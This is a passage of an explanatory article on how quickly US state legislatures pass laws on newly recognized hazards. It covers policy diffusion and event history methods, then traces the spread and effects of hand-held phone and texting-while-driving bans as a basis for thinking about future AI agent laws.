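# How quickly legislatures pass laws on newly recognized technological hazards, and what that predicts for AI

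## How the gap between a hazard and a law is measured

Laws on a dangerous technology usually come some years after the danger becomes known, and the delay varies widely even between similar hazards. Most US states banned texting while driving within about three years of the first state's ban, but bans on holding a phone while driving took about two decades to reach half the states.

Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how laws spread among the US states. Their methods make it possible to compare the delay between a hazard and a law across different hazards, such as drunk driving and data breaches. The record of these earlier hazards also gives a rough basis for estimating when legislatures will pass laws on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human approval of each step.

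### Dates and delays

Four dates describe a hazard's legal history: the recognition date, the date of the first statute aimed at the hazard, and the dates of the twenty-fifth and forty-fifth states' statutes. The recognition date is the date of the first widely cited study, official warning or publicly reported incident that tied harm to the technology. The first-law lag runs from the recognition date to the first statute, and the half-adoption time runs from the first state statute to the twenty-fifth.

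The count stops at the forty-fifth state to pass a law because the last few states may never act. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) examined the 83 policies, from a large database of state legislation, that at least 42 states had adopted since 1964. Of those, 64 had reached forty-five states and only 18 had reached all fifty.

Statute dates are public record, but researchers must choose between the date a law passed and the date it took effect. The year of passage is the better measure of how fast a legislature moves. In North Dakota, for example, most bills take effect on August 1 after the session, but a bill with an emergency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, takes effect as soon as the secretary of state receives it.

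The recognition date is much harder to determine. In an invented example, engineers publish a test in 2004 showing that a home battery can catch fire, a federal safety agency issues a warning in 2009, and in 2012 a fire kills a family and makes national news. The first state passes a law in 2014, the twenty-fifth in 2019 and the forty-fifth in 2023. The first-law lag is then ten, five or two years, depending on which event counts as recognition. The half-adoption time is five years in every case.

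By the definition above, the 2004 test counts if it was widely cited. But studies often become widely cited because a later disaster or a pending bill drew attention to them, so a researcher who works backward from the law will tend to find an early warning, and therefore a long lag. Compared with another hazard whose first-law lag was four years, the battery laws look slow or quick depending on whether the 2004 test counts. First-law lags are best treated as accurate to within a few years, and half-adoption times are more reliable.

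Another bias makes lags look shorter overall, because a hazard on which no legislature ever acted has no first-law lag and is left out of any list of lags. Mallinson and Jansa describe a similar "pro-innovation bias" in research on state laws, which mostly covers policies that many states adopted.

### Fifty legislatures and their calendars

The states are convenient to compare because they meet the same hazard at roughly the same time, under one federal constitution, and each leaves a dated record of what it did. Comparing countries would also mean allowing for different courts, press and road systems. There is also more data on the states. Mallinson and Jansa know of no comparably large collection of adoption dates for countries or local governments.

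A sponsor introduces a state bill in one house of the legislature. A committee may hold hearings on the bill and amend it, or may never take it up. If the committee approves it and the full house passes it, the bill goes to the other house, which repeats the process (Nebraska has only one house). The two houses must then agree on a single text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. A bill that has not cleared every step by the deadline dies, and its sponsor has to start again.

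Many state legislatures have little time to pass laws. The average session lasts 120 days, according to Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* shows that 46 legislatures meet every year, while those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. Texas limits its regular sessions to 140 days, according to The Texas Tribune's *Does the Texas Legislature work full time?* (2018). If a hazard had come to light there in July 2023, the next regular session would have been eighteen months away.

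The four states whose legislatures don't meet every year are too few to delay the twenty-fifth adoption, but the legislative calendar used to matter much more. In the early 1960s, according to NCSL's undated guide *Legislative Sessions*, only 19 legislatures met yearly, and 28 of the other 31 met only in odd years. That left 22 in regular session in an even year. Unless governors called special sessions, a law that one state first passed at the end of an odd-year session could not reach half the states until the next odd year. By the mid-1970s, 41 legislatures met yearly. Any comparison of an old hazard with a recent one has to allow for this change, since part of the older delay came from the calendar.

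The minimum gap set by the legislative calendar is not strict, because every governor can call a special session and, by NCSL's count, the legislature can call one too in 33 states. In *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, Boehmke and Skinner (2012) assembled adoption dates for more than 180 policies and noticed that states frequently adopt policies in off years.

Staff and working hours also matter. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) classifies 10 state legislatures as full-time, 26 as hybrid and 14 as part-time. Members of part-time legislatures spent the equivalent of 57 percent of a full-time job on legislative work in 2014, compared with 84 percent for members of full-time ones. Part-time legislatures had an average of 160 staff, compared with 1,250 for full-time ones. A part-time legislature probably finds it easier to adapt another state's bill on an unfamiliar technology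 than to draft its own.

Some people want legislatures to be slow. NCSL lists protection against hasty lawmaking among the arguments for meeting every second year. Prairie Public's *Annual session bill fails in Senate* (2025) reports that North Dakota's Senate voted down yearly sessions in 2025, although the chairman of its appropriations committee argued that the ability to react was growing more important. He was talking about swings in commodity prices and state revenue, but his argument applies equally to new hazards.

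### Policy diffusion

Lawmakers watch what other states do, so the fifty states are not independent trials. Policy diffusion is the spread of a law from one government to others that are influenced by the earlier adopters. Jack Walker began the modern research with a 1969 study of 88 state programs, in which he asked why some states tended to adopt programs sooner than others. He counted a program as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, even if it was old elsewhere.

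Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, looked instead at the shape of the spread, using twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. Plotted over time, the cumulative number of adopters often makes an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. Gray explained the shape by contact between officials of states that had the law and officials of states that did not, and wrote it as

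A(t+1) − A(t) = b × A(t) × (L − A(t))

where A(t) is the share of states that have adopted by year t, L is the largest share that ever could, and b measures how readily contact produces a new adoption. Gray's highest estimate of b was 0.38, for old-age assistance. With that value, and with every state able to adopt (L = 1), the yearly gain is 3.4 percentage points when a tenth of the states have the law, 9.5 points when half do, and 3.4 points again when nine-tenths do.

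The equation fitted all twelve laws closely, but that is weaker support than it sounds. A straight-line equation fitted nearly as well, and the contact term made a significant improvement for only six of the twelve. Mothers' aid, an early form of welfare for dependent children, did not follow the curve at all: eighteen states passed it in 1913, the second year of its spread. Gray connected the burst to the Progressive movement, which was much stronger in those eighteen states than in the later adopters, and thought that a White House conference of 1909 had helped the idea travel. Hazards can produce the same pattern when one event reaches every legislature at once. (The Bass model adds a term for such an outside push.)

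*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguished four ways that policies spread and found evidence for all of them in a study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means that lawmakers adopt a law after seeing it succeed elsewhere, either in its effects or at the polls. Shipan and Volden compare this to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it. Since success is hard to observe, lawmakers may take the absence of a repeal as a sign that a law works. Learning about safety is slow because injury figures from the first states take a year or more to accumulate. Learning is therefore a doubtful explanation for a law that most states pass within three years, unless lawmakers learned that voters liked it.

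Imitation is copying another government in order to resemble it, with little regard for the results. Shipan and Volden tested for imitation by checking whether a city was more likely to restrict smoking after its nearest larger neighbor had done so. It was, but the effect faded sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms.

Competition between states can encourage or discourage a new law. Berry and Berry (1990) pointed out in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* that residents of a state without a lottery can buy tickets in a neighboring state, which gives their own legislature a reason to start one. When a law imposes costs on business, lawmakers instead fear that customers or employers will leave for a state without it. Safety laws that regulate an industry can face this second kind of pressure, but a ban on texting while driving is much less exposed to it.

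Coercion comes from a higher level of government. Congress cannot order a state to pass a traffic law, but it can offer money to states that pass one (a federal incentive) or withhold money from states that do not (a federal sanction). The threat of losing highway funds led states to raise their drinking ages. Such pressure can speed up adoption sharply. In Gray's data, nine states had merit systems for welfare employees before the Social Security Act of 1935, 32 more set them up after it passed, and the last seven followed once the federal Social Security Board required them. Higher governments can also stop a law from spreading through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law or state law displaces a city's. The tobacco industry promoted state preemption to block stricter city ordinances. Some scholars leave coercion out of the list of mechanisms; Gilardi (2016) finds consensus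 on only three: learning, emulation (imitation) and competition.

Any of these can make a state likelier to act once its neighbors have, so researchers cannot tell from the order of adoption alone which one was at work, or whether the states influenced each other at all. Two neighboring states may pass the same law a year apart because they have similar voters and budgets.

### Event history analysis

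Berry and Berry introduced event history analysis to this research to deal with that problem. The method estimates the chance that a state without a particular law adopts it in a given year. Each observation is a state-year, meaning one state in one year.

Suppose five states, A to E, lie in a row from west to east, and each borders only the states next to it. State A passes the first law on some hazard in year 1, and the study ends after year 4.

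| Year | Still at risk | Adopt that year | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | none | 0 in 4 (0%) |
| 3 | B, C, D, E | B, C | 2 in 4 (50%) |
| 4 | D, E | D | 1 in 2 (50%) |

A state is "at risk" in a given year if it could still adopt the law. It leaves this risk set once it adopts, and by convention no state enters before the year of the first adoption. The hazard rate is the chance that an at-risk state adopts the law in a given year. "Hazard" is a statistical term here and does not refer to a dangerous technology. The table has 15 state-years and four adoptions over four years, so the average hazard rate is 4 in 15, or 27 percent.

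A predictor splits the state-years into groups. One example is whether a bordering state already had the law when the year began. This was the case in three state-years (B in years 2 and 3, D in year 4), and two of those, or 67 percent, ended in adoption. Of the other twelve, two ended in adoption, or 17 percent. The odds of adoption were 2 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 5 in the second, an odds ratio of ten.

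Real studies have many predictors, so researchers fit an equation, usually a logit or probit model, that turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability between 0 and 1. Each weight shows how the probability changes with one predictor while the others stay fixed. If neighbors act at similar times only because they have similar budgets, the weight on neighbors should shrink toward zero once the equation includes budgets.

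Berry and Berry applied this method to state lotteries from 1964 to 1986, using about 900 state-years, about 3 percent of which included an adoption. Having neighbors with lotteries still made adoption more likely after allowing for income, religion, state finances and elections. For a typical state in the year of a governor's election, the estimated chance of adopting a lottery was 1.3 percent if no neighbor had one, 4.2 percent if two did and 23.4 percent if six did. In the year after an election, the chance ranged only from 0.1 to 6.5 percent. Berry and Berry had expected states under single-party control to adopt more readily, but those states adopted less readily. The method can be used to study safety laws, but the numbers should not be carried over, since a lottery is a popular way to raise money and ticket buyers cross borders.

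State E had not acted when the study ended, so its record is right-censored, meaning that any adoption would fall past the right-hand end of the timeline. Event history analysis still counts E's four years without a law. Leaving E out would raise the average chance from 27 percent to 36 percent (4 in 11) and make the states look quicker than they were. Walker's earlier method scored each state from one, for the first adopter, down to zero, for the last, and also gave zero to every state that had not acted. Boehmke and Skinner showed that this biases the scores, because most of the states that had not acted would not have been the last to adopt.

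Keeping E in the count still assumes that E might eventually act. Some states never will, perhaps because their constitutions forbid the law or their voters oppose it, so Gray estimated the limit L for each law. More recent "cure" models estimate the probability that a given state will never adopt the law.

Even with the right model, a study done early can mislead. In the five-state example, if D had not adopted the law in year 4, the odds ratio for neighbors would have been 2.5 instead of 10. Mallinson and Jansa found the same problem with real laws when they re-estimated a standard model for each of their 83 policies, adding one year of adoptions at a time. The estimated effect of neighbors varied widely until roughly 20 states had acted, and results gained and lost statistical significance even after that. As reviewers, they have seen some early studies based on only 8 to 12 adoptions.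 Lotteries had reached 27 states when Berry and Berry's data ended, and 44 by 2013.

Half-adoption times can also be censored. If fourteen states have passed a law in the four years since the first state did, its half-adoption time is longer than four years, but the dates alone can't establish it more precisely. Mallinson and Jansa cite state AI policies as an example still at this early stage, when it is hard to know how far along the adoption curve a law is.

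## Bans on hand-held calls and on texting while driving

US states regulate phone use by drivers mainly through two kinds of law. A hand-held ban forbids all drivers to hold a phone but usually allows hands-free use. A texting ban forbids all drivers to read or type messages at the wheel but may still let them hold a phone to the ear. Both deal with the same device, but texting bans spread much faster. Differences between legislatures in calendars or staffing explain little of that gap, because the same fifty legislatures considered both kinds of law over roughly the same years.

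### The 1997 study

Cell phones spread quickly in the 1990s. In 1995 the US had more new subscribers than births. Many people suspected that phones distracted drivers, but the evidence was thin. Experiments with driving simulators found that phone use impaired some aspects of driving, while industry-sponsored surveys found no added risk.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani's *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997) gave the first widely cited estimate from real crashes of how phone use affects the risk of a collision. Assigning drivers at random to use phones would have been impractical and possibly unethical, so they used a case-crossover design, which compares each person with the same person at another time. They recruited drivers who came to a collision reporting center in Toronto in 1994 and 1995 after crashes that caused substantial damage but no injuries.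 They obtained billing records for 699 drivers who owned cell phones, then checked whether each had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash and in the same ten minutes of the previous day. Age, eyesight, temperament and driving record don't change from one day to the next, so they cancel out in this comparison.

Of the 699 drivers, 170 had used the phone just before the crash and 37 had used it in the control period a day earlier. Thirteen had done both and so don't affect the estimate. That leaves 157 drivers who used the phone only before the crash and 24 who used it only the day before, a ratio of 6.5. This ratio is too high because some drivers were not on the road during the control period and so had less reason to call from a car. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35 percent had not been driving at that time. Multiplying 6.5 by the remaining 65 percent gives a relative risk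 of about 4.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 6.5. Redelmeier and Tibshirani compared the risk to that of driving with a blood alcohol level at the legal limit.

The study found no safety advantage for hands-free phones. Their relative risk of a collision was 5.9, against 3.9 for hand-held phones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers thought this was probably because the problem is drivers' limited attention rather than having a hand occupied. They wrote that their data did not support laws that restrict only hand-held phones, but every US hand-held ban is such a law, since no state bans all phone use for all drivers.

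The study had limits that mattered in the later debates. It showed an association between phone use and collisions, but a stressful day could lead someone both to make more calls and to drive worse. It covered no injuries or deaths and did not establish which driver was at fault. Phones also had benefits, as 39 percent of the drivers used them to call emergency services after the crash. Because most calls were short and infrequent, the growth in phones had not produced a dramatic rise in collisions, so crash totals alone would not have shown legislators the problem in 1997.

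### How the two bans spread

New York passed the first state ban on hand-held calls in 2001, and it took effect that November. Washington State passed the first law aimed specifically at texting in 2007. In the table below, the figures up to 2014 are counts based on the effective dates listed in McCartt, Kidd and Teoh's *Driver Cellphone and Texting Bans in the United States* (2014), a review from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The 2023 figures come from Kitch's *Text You Later* (2023), an article for NCSL, and the 2026 figures come from IIHS's *Electronic device laws* (2026).

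| Date | States with a hand-held ban | States with a texting ban |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 3 | 2 |
| January 2009 | 5 | 7 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 19 |
| January 2011 | 8 | 30 |
| January 2012 | 9 | 34 |
| January 2014 | 12 | 41 |
| October 2016 | 14 | 46 |
| October 2023 | 27 | 49 |
| April 2026 | 32, or 33 with Ohio | 49 |

Counts of these bans differ slightly because of Connecticut and Ohio. Connecticut's 2005 hand-held law also covered text messages, so the table lists it under both bans, although most histories of texting bans begin with Washington. Ohio forbids drivers to use a phone by hand but lets them hold it to the ear during a call. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, includes Ohio in its count of 33 hand-held bans. Texas banned texting in 2017, and Montana is now the only state without a texting ban.

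Legislatures have passed hand-held bans faster recently. They passed 14 in the first fifteen years and 19 in the next nine. Kitch reports that the number of bans rose from 18 to 27 between 2019 and 2023.

The early texting bans spread too fast for Gray's equation. If contact between states fully explained their spread, b should stay about the same from year to year. In 2009 the share of states with a texting ban rose from 14 to 38 percent. The equation gives 0.24 = b × 0.14 × 0.86, so b is about 2.0, five times the highest value Gray found. The same calculation gives 2.6 for 2008, 0.9 for 2010 and 0.3 for 2011. This steep fall suggests that something outside the states pushed many of them to act at once, and that the states still without bans at the end were reluctant to pass them.

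### The delays compared

The recognition date for hand-held calls is February 1997, when the Toronto study appeared and its two researchers gave more than fifty media interviews in a week. The date is disputable because the simulator experiments came earlier. Brazil, Israel and Australia also already had laws against using a phone while driving, so worldwide the first law preceded the first good evidence. For the American states, 1997 is still the most defensible choice, since the study was the main scientific support for the laws that followed.

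No study marks the date when texting while driving was recognized as a hazard. Few people sent text messages in 1997, and the research on texting drivers that McCartt and colleagues reviewed dates from 2009 and later, after Washington State's ban. The date could be 1997, if texting counts as one more way of using a phone at the wheel, which was already known to be dangerous. It could also be December 2006, when a driver looking at his BlackBerry caused a pile-up on Interstate 5 in Seattle. Washington's legislature passed its ban the following spring.

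| | Hand-held ban | Texting ban |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition date | 1997 | 1997, or December 2006 |
| First state law | 2001 (New York) | 2007 (Washington) |
| First-law lag | 4 years | 10 years, or under 1 year |
| Twenty-fifth state | 2023 | 2010 |
| Half-adoption time | 22 years | 3 years |
| Forty-fifth state | not reached (33 by April 2026) | 2015 |
| Time to forty-five states | more than 25 years | 8 years |

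The first-law lag for texting could be among the longest or the shortest of any hazard, depending on which date is accepted, so it is weak evidence. The half-adoption times are much more certain. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported 24 hand-held bans before Ohio, Michigan, Alabama and Missouri passed theirs in 2023, so the twenty-fifth came that year whether or not Ohio's counts. Counting texting bans from Connecticut's 2005 law would lengthen their half-adoption time to five years, still less than a quarter of the time for hand-held bans.

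### What the adoption dates can and can't explain

Event history analysis is the natural way to find out why some states acted sooner than others, but there appears to be no widely cited study of this kind for either ban. Researchers have used the laws' dates mainly to study whether the laws reduce crashes. *State Laws Restricting Driver Use of Mobile Communications Devices* (2011), a dataset of the laws in force from 1992 to 2010, was meant for that purpose too.

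The dates allow a rough check on the influence of neighbors. At the start of 2010, six states had a hand-held ban in force: New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, California, Oregon and Washington. Eight of the other 44 states bordered at least one of them, and all eight have since passed a ban. Of the remaining 36 states, 19 have done so, counting Ohio.

The difference is consistent with states influencing their neighbors, but similar voters in the Northeast and on the West Coast could also explain it. Having neighbors with a law does not guarantee that a state will pass one. Kentucky is surrounded by states with hand-held bans, and Senator Jimmy Higdon cited this in support of his bill in Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Higdon to Introduce Phone Down Kentucky Act During 2026 Legislative Session* (2025). The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 28* (2026) page shows that the bill passed the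 Senate 31 to 7 in January 2026. The House sent it to a committee in March and took no further action.

Cities can also set an example for their state, but GHSA counts at least ten states that forbid cities from passing their own distracted-driving bans. Four of those ten (Florida, Kentucky, Mississippi and Oklahoma) still have no general hand-held ban.

### Weak crash data

Data on injuries from phone use, an obvious candidate for what moves a legislature, were poor throughout. A police officer at a crash can rarely tell whether the driver was on the phone. Drivers are unlikely to volunteer it, especially where it is illegal, and there is usually no other evidence at the scene. No test can detect a call that has ended the way a breath test detects drinking. Investigators can ask the phone company for records, as they sometimes do after a death, but that is too slow for an ordinary collision.

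McCartt and colleagues describe large differences between states in the national statistics on distracted driving. Between 1997 and 2007, New Mexico attributed 45 to 63 percent of its crash deaths to distraction, while California attributed 6 to 26 percent. Drivers in the two states can't have differed that much, so the gap must come mostly from how officers filled in the forms. Federal officials changed the coding in 2010, but the anomalies continued.

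States improved their crash report forms while they were passing the laws. In a GHSA survey from around 2010, reported by Automotive Fleet, 43 states collected distraction data on crash reports. Now all but Connecticut and New Hampshire do. Officially, 3,208 people died in 2024 in crashes that involved distraction, though GHSA thinks the true number is much higher. The official count also includes distractions other than phones, such as eating, grooming and daydreaming.

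Research on crash risk did not settle the matter either. A 2005 study of crashes that injured drivers used the Toronto method and again found a fourfold risk. But a study of customers of OnStar, a hands-free phone service built into cars, found no significant difference in crash rates between periods with and without calls. Another study looked at phone plans that became cheaper at 9 p.m. Drivers made more calls after that hour, but crashes did not increase.

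The evidence on texting was even thinner. A 2009 study of large-truck drivers found that the odds of a crash or near-crash were 23 times as high while texting, and a study of ordinary drivers found about double the risk. Actual crashes made up less than 2 percent of the events in both studies. In 2014, McCartt and colleagues could find no study that estimated the risk of an actual crash from texting, and by then 41 states had banned it. Good injury data therefore can't explain why states banned texting quickly.

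Data may have helped slightly in Texas, which was late to ban texting while driving. The legislature passed a ban in 2011, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it. According to Vital Record, Texas A&M University's health magazine, supporters of a new bill in 2017 cited the university's research that a statewide ban could prevent 90 deaths a year. The bill became law, but by then Texas had a new governor and 46 other states had passed bans.

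### The growth of texting, crashes in the news and the federal summit

Americans sent 9.8 billion text messages in December 2005 and more than 110 billion in December 2008, according to an October 2009 article in PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication. By then, 18 states had passed texting bans for all drivers since 2007. The article's writer gave the number of messages as the first of three reasons the bans passed so quickly.

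The elevenfold increase in three years reached every state at once, so it could have supplied the kind of common push that the falling value of b implies. But cell phones also multiplied in the 1990s without producing a rush of hand-held bans, so growth alone is not enough to cause one. The two technologies may have differed in who used them. Business customers had been making calls from their cars since the 1980s, while texting was a newer habit, most common among teenagers and young adults, whom legislators were used to restricting. By January 2014, 37 states had special phone laws for young drivers. This explanation is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it.

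There is better evidence that crashes in the news led to laws, though only in particular states. In Utah in 2006, a college-aged driver named Reggie Shaw drifted across the center line and caused a crash that killed two scientists. Investigators used his phone records to show that he had been texting. The crash is directly linked to the state's ban, which took effect in May 2009, because Shaw later spoke to legislators in favor of it.

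The deadliest event is weaker evidence that crashes lead to laws. In September 2008 a collision between a commuter train and a freight train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, killed 25 people. Federal investigators blamed the commuter train's engineer, who had been texting. California's governor signed a ban on texting by drivers less than two weeks later. The legislature had passed the bill before the crash, so the short gap between the two dates is misleading.

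Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood held a national summit on distracted driving in Washington on September 30 and October 1, 2009, and President Obama ordered federal employees not to text while driving on government business. The summit was widely covered, but it came too late to start the wave of bans, because all eighteen that PropertyCasualty360 counted came before it or at about the same time.

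The summit could still have helped keep up the pace of new bans. During 2009, bans took effect in 12 of the 43 states that had none at the start of the year (28 percent). In 2010, after the summit, they took effect in 11 of the remaining 31 (35 percent). The rise is small and based on few states, but one would expect the rate to fall as the keenest states dropped out of the count. Nevada and North Dakota, whose legislatures did not meet in regular session in 2010, passed bans in 2011.

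Congress created grants for states with distracted-driving laws only in 2012, when more than thirty states already had texting bans, so federal money was not a factor in those bans.

### The wireless industry and insurers

The wireless industry had more to lose from hand-held bans than from texting bans. Phone companies charged by the minute in the 1990s, so they would lose revenue if drivers stopped making calls. The industry's trade association, CTIA, opposed the early hand-held bills. By 2009 it supported bans on texting while driving and had stopped opposing hand-held bans.

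This difference in position matches the difference in speed for the first decade, so industry opposition is a reasonable partial explanation for the slow start of the hand-held bans. It doesn't explain why only eight more states passed hand-held bans from 2010 through 2016, when the main industry group was no longer fighting them. The effect of the early opposition is also hard to measure, because it would show up as bills that died in committee for reasons nobody recorded.

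Insurers have an interest in fewer crashes because they pay for them, but research from the insurance side did not make the case for these laws easier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published some of the most skeptical work on whether the bans reduce crashes, including the review by McCartt and colleagues.

In 2021, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers who work on insurance, adopted a model hands-free law for states to copy. It renewed the model in August 2026 and cited crash data from states with such laws (Recamara 2026, *NCOIL readopts distracted driving model law as states report double-digit crash drops*). Twenty-four states already had hand-held bans when the model first appeared, and nine have passed them since. The model may have saved some of the nine from drafting their own bills, but bans had begun to spread faster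 before it appeared.

### Bereaved families

Families of people killed by distracted drivers have led many of the campaigns for hand-held bans. In Pennsylvania, Eileen Miller campaigned for twelve years after her son Paul's death, she told the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (*'Finally here'*, 2026). The state's law is named after him. Its sponsor, state senator Rosemary Brown, had worked on the issue for more than a decade when the bill passed in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). By then all of Pennsylvania's neighbors had restricted hand-held use. Some legislators had feared that police would use the law to stop Black drivers, and the final version required officers to collect data on the drivers they stopped.

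The Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Implementation of Distracted Driving Laws Throughout the United States* (2025) reports that Missouri lawmakers from both parties had proposed more than 80 bills on phone use while driving since 2010. One of the seven introduced in 2022 went to the House's "Downsizing State Government Committee," where a member objected that police might use it to pull people over at random. Randall Siddens's widow pressed for a law after a distracted driver killed him, and in 2023 the state passed one with his name in its title.

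These cases show that families can keep a bill alive for years and become the public face of a law when it passes, but not that they make laws pass sooner. In Montana, a 2025 bill in memory of a woman from Anaconda passed the Senate 33 to 17. The House Judiciary Committee then postponed it indefinitely, and two motions to take it out of the committee failed, one by a single vote. The most damaging objection was that the fines would be a way to raise revenue. Montana's legislature won't meet in regular session again until 2027. In Kentucky, Higdon based his case partly on the death of a two-year-old, and his bill also stalled.

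Iowa offers the best evidence of how a stalled ban can pass. Hand-held bills had failed there since 2019. One passed the Senate in 2023 but died in the House, where some members wanted to combine it with a ban on traffic cameras. Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa governor signs law banning handheld cellphone use while driving* (2025) reports that Governor Kim Reynolds used her annual address in January 2025 to ask the legislature to "finally" send her the bill. Senators introduced it again that month, and both houses passed it by March 26. She signed it on April 2, eleven weeks after her address, with victims' relatives around her. Families and police groups had already been campaigning for the ban, but the governor had not previously made it a priority.

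### What each ban asks of drivers

A texting ban takes very little away from most drivers, who can still make calls and, in many states, dial. It is also easy to explain, because nobody can read a message and watch the road at the same time. A hand-held ban affects a much more common habit. In a 2009 telephone survey that McCartt and colleagues cite, 69 percent of drivers in states without such a ban said they used a phone while driving.

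Legislators seem to prefer the milder version of a law. Nine of the 41 states that had banned texting by January 2014, including Washington and New York, began with secondary enforcement, under which police could ticket a driver for texting only after stopping the car for something else. Washington kept that limit until June 2010. Alabama and Missouri also began their hand-held bans with secondary enforcement.

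Other states ban phone use only in certain places. In *Governor Kelly Signs Bipartisan Bill Reducing Distracted Drivers* (2026), the Office of the Kansas Governor announced a ban on phone use in school and construction zones, and IIHS lists similar partial bans in Arkansas, Florida, Oklahoma, Texas and Wisconsin. Six of the 17 states without a general hand-held ban therefore have a partial one. This pattern is the strongest evidence that being narrow helped the texting ban spread.

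Texting bans are also harder to enforce than hand-held bans, because a driver can tell the officer that he was only dialing. GHSA gives this as a reason to prefer hand-held bans, and Higdon described his bill as a way to close loopholes in Kentucky's texting law. Texting bans may have delayed hand-held bans at first, by letting legislators feel that they had dealt with phones, and helped them later, when police complained. The timing is consistent with this, but there is no direct evidence that texting bans delayed hand-held bans.

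Drivers' attachment to calling is harder to assess, because people often break rules they support. Bicycle Colorado (2024), in a fact sheet for a hand-held bill, cites a 2019 national survey in which 76 percent of drivers supported a law against holding a phone to talk. That suggests public opinion was not an obstacle to a ban. But in 2013, GHSA's Jonathan Adkins told Newsday that one of the main difficulties for states was that drivers knew phone use was dangerous and disapproved of it, yet would not stop. Legislators may well expect drivers who support a ban to resent being ticketed under it.

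The recorded objections in Missouri, Montana and Pennsylvania were about police stops and fines, and hardly about the right to make a call. These objections apply less strongly to texting bans, which are hard to enforce and so lead to fewer stops. It therefore seems likely that concern about enforcement delayed the hand-held bans more than people's attachment to their phones did.

### Phone bans in other countries

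A national ban covers the whole country at once, so it avoids the slow spread from state to state. Great Britain's ban on hand-held phones took effect on December 1, 2003, six years after the Toronto study and two years after New York's law. The Transport Secretary made it by regulation under an existing road traffic act, so it did not need a new act of Parliament. It covered both calls and messages, so Britain did not need a separate texting ban. The original penalty was a fixed fine of £30. The government added penalty points to the driver's license in 2007, and in 2017 it raised the penalty to £200 and six points. Canada regulates drivers through its provinces, and its record is closer to the American one. Newfoundland and Labrador banned hand-held phones in 2003, but Ontario, where Redelmeier and Tibshirani had collected their data, did so only in October 2009.

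## Whether the phone bans worked, and how states rewrote them

Thirty states had a texting ban by January 2011, but a first statute may do little to change drivers' behavior. Several states quickly passed a weak ban, then took another decade or more to replace it. Measures of legislative speed should therefore include the time from the first statute to one that changes behavior. That time is hard to measure because researchers disagree about which bans had any effect.

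### Calling and texting after the bans

Bans on hand-held calls reduced them soon after taking effect. IIHS's *Bans reduce phone use, but what about crashes?* (2014) describes roadside counts in New York, Connecticut and the District of Columbia up to seven years after their bans. Hand-held conversations were 24 to 76 percent less common than researchers would have expected without a ban. Some drivers switched to hands-free calls, but McCartt and colleagues found that drivers in states with bans also used phones less overall.

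Texting bans had much less effect. In the survey *National reported patterns of driver cell phone use in the United States*, 12 percent of drivers in states with a texting ban said they texted while driving, compared with 14 percent in states without one. Among drivers aged 18 to 24, the figures were 45 and 48 percent. The real difference may be smaller, since people are less likely to admit to texting where it is illegal.

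### Texting bans and crashes

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyzes insurance claims, published an early evaluation of texting bans in 2010. According to Insurance Journal's *Study* (2010), HLDI compared changes in collision claims in four states that had banned texting in 2008 or at the start of 2009 (California, Louisiana, Minnesota and Washington) with changes in nearby states whose texting laws had stayed much the same. It used claims from the months before and after each ban. Claims rose in all four states relative to their neighbors, from 1 percent in Washington (not statistically significant) to about 9 percent in Minnesota. The largest increase for any group was 12 percent, among California drivers under 25.

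Abouk and Adams (2013), in *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways*, studied deaths from 2007 to 2010 in a narrower set of crashes, those involving a single vehicle with only the driver in it, where distraction is a likely cause. They compared the change in deaths in states that passed a law with the change over the same period in states that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Bans that covered all drivers and allowed primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver for texting alone, reduced these deaths by 8 percent, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, where the two economists worked. That reduction disappeared within a few months. Bans with secondary enforcement had no effect at best.

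Abouk and Adams concluded that drivers had reacted to the announcement of a ban and then returned to old habits when nobody stopped them. In Mother Jones' *Why Texting-While-Driving Bans Don't Work* (2013), Adams cited Washington State's early ban as one that people took seriously for a time. That example doesn't fit well with the study's main result, because Washington's ban allowed only secondary enforcement for most of the period studied.

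Ferdinand, Menachemi and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Texting Laws on Motor Vehicular Fatalities in the United States*, analyzed all traffic deaths in 48 states from 2000 to 2010. They found 3 percent fewer deaths under primary bans for all drivers and no reduction under secondary bans. The 3 percent result is borderline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5 percent reduction to none, according to Ferdinand's 2014 lecture *Texting Bans and Roadway Safety*. Some other estimates from the same model are hard to believe, such as a 37 percent reduction in deaths from laws that suspend drunk drivers' licenses. In a companion study of hospital admissions in 19 states, texting bans were associated with an 8 percent decrease and hand-held bans with a 26 percent increase. Hand-held bans are unlikely to have caused that increase, so the model was probably picking up other differences between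 the states.

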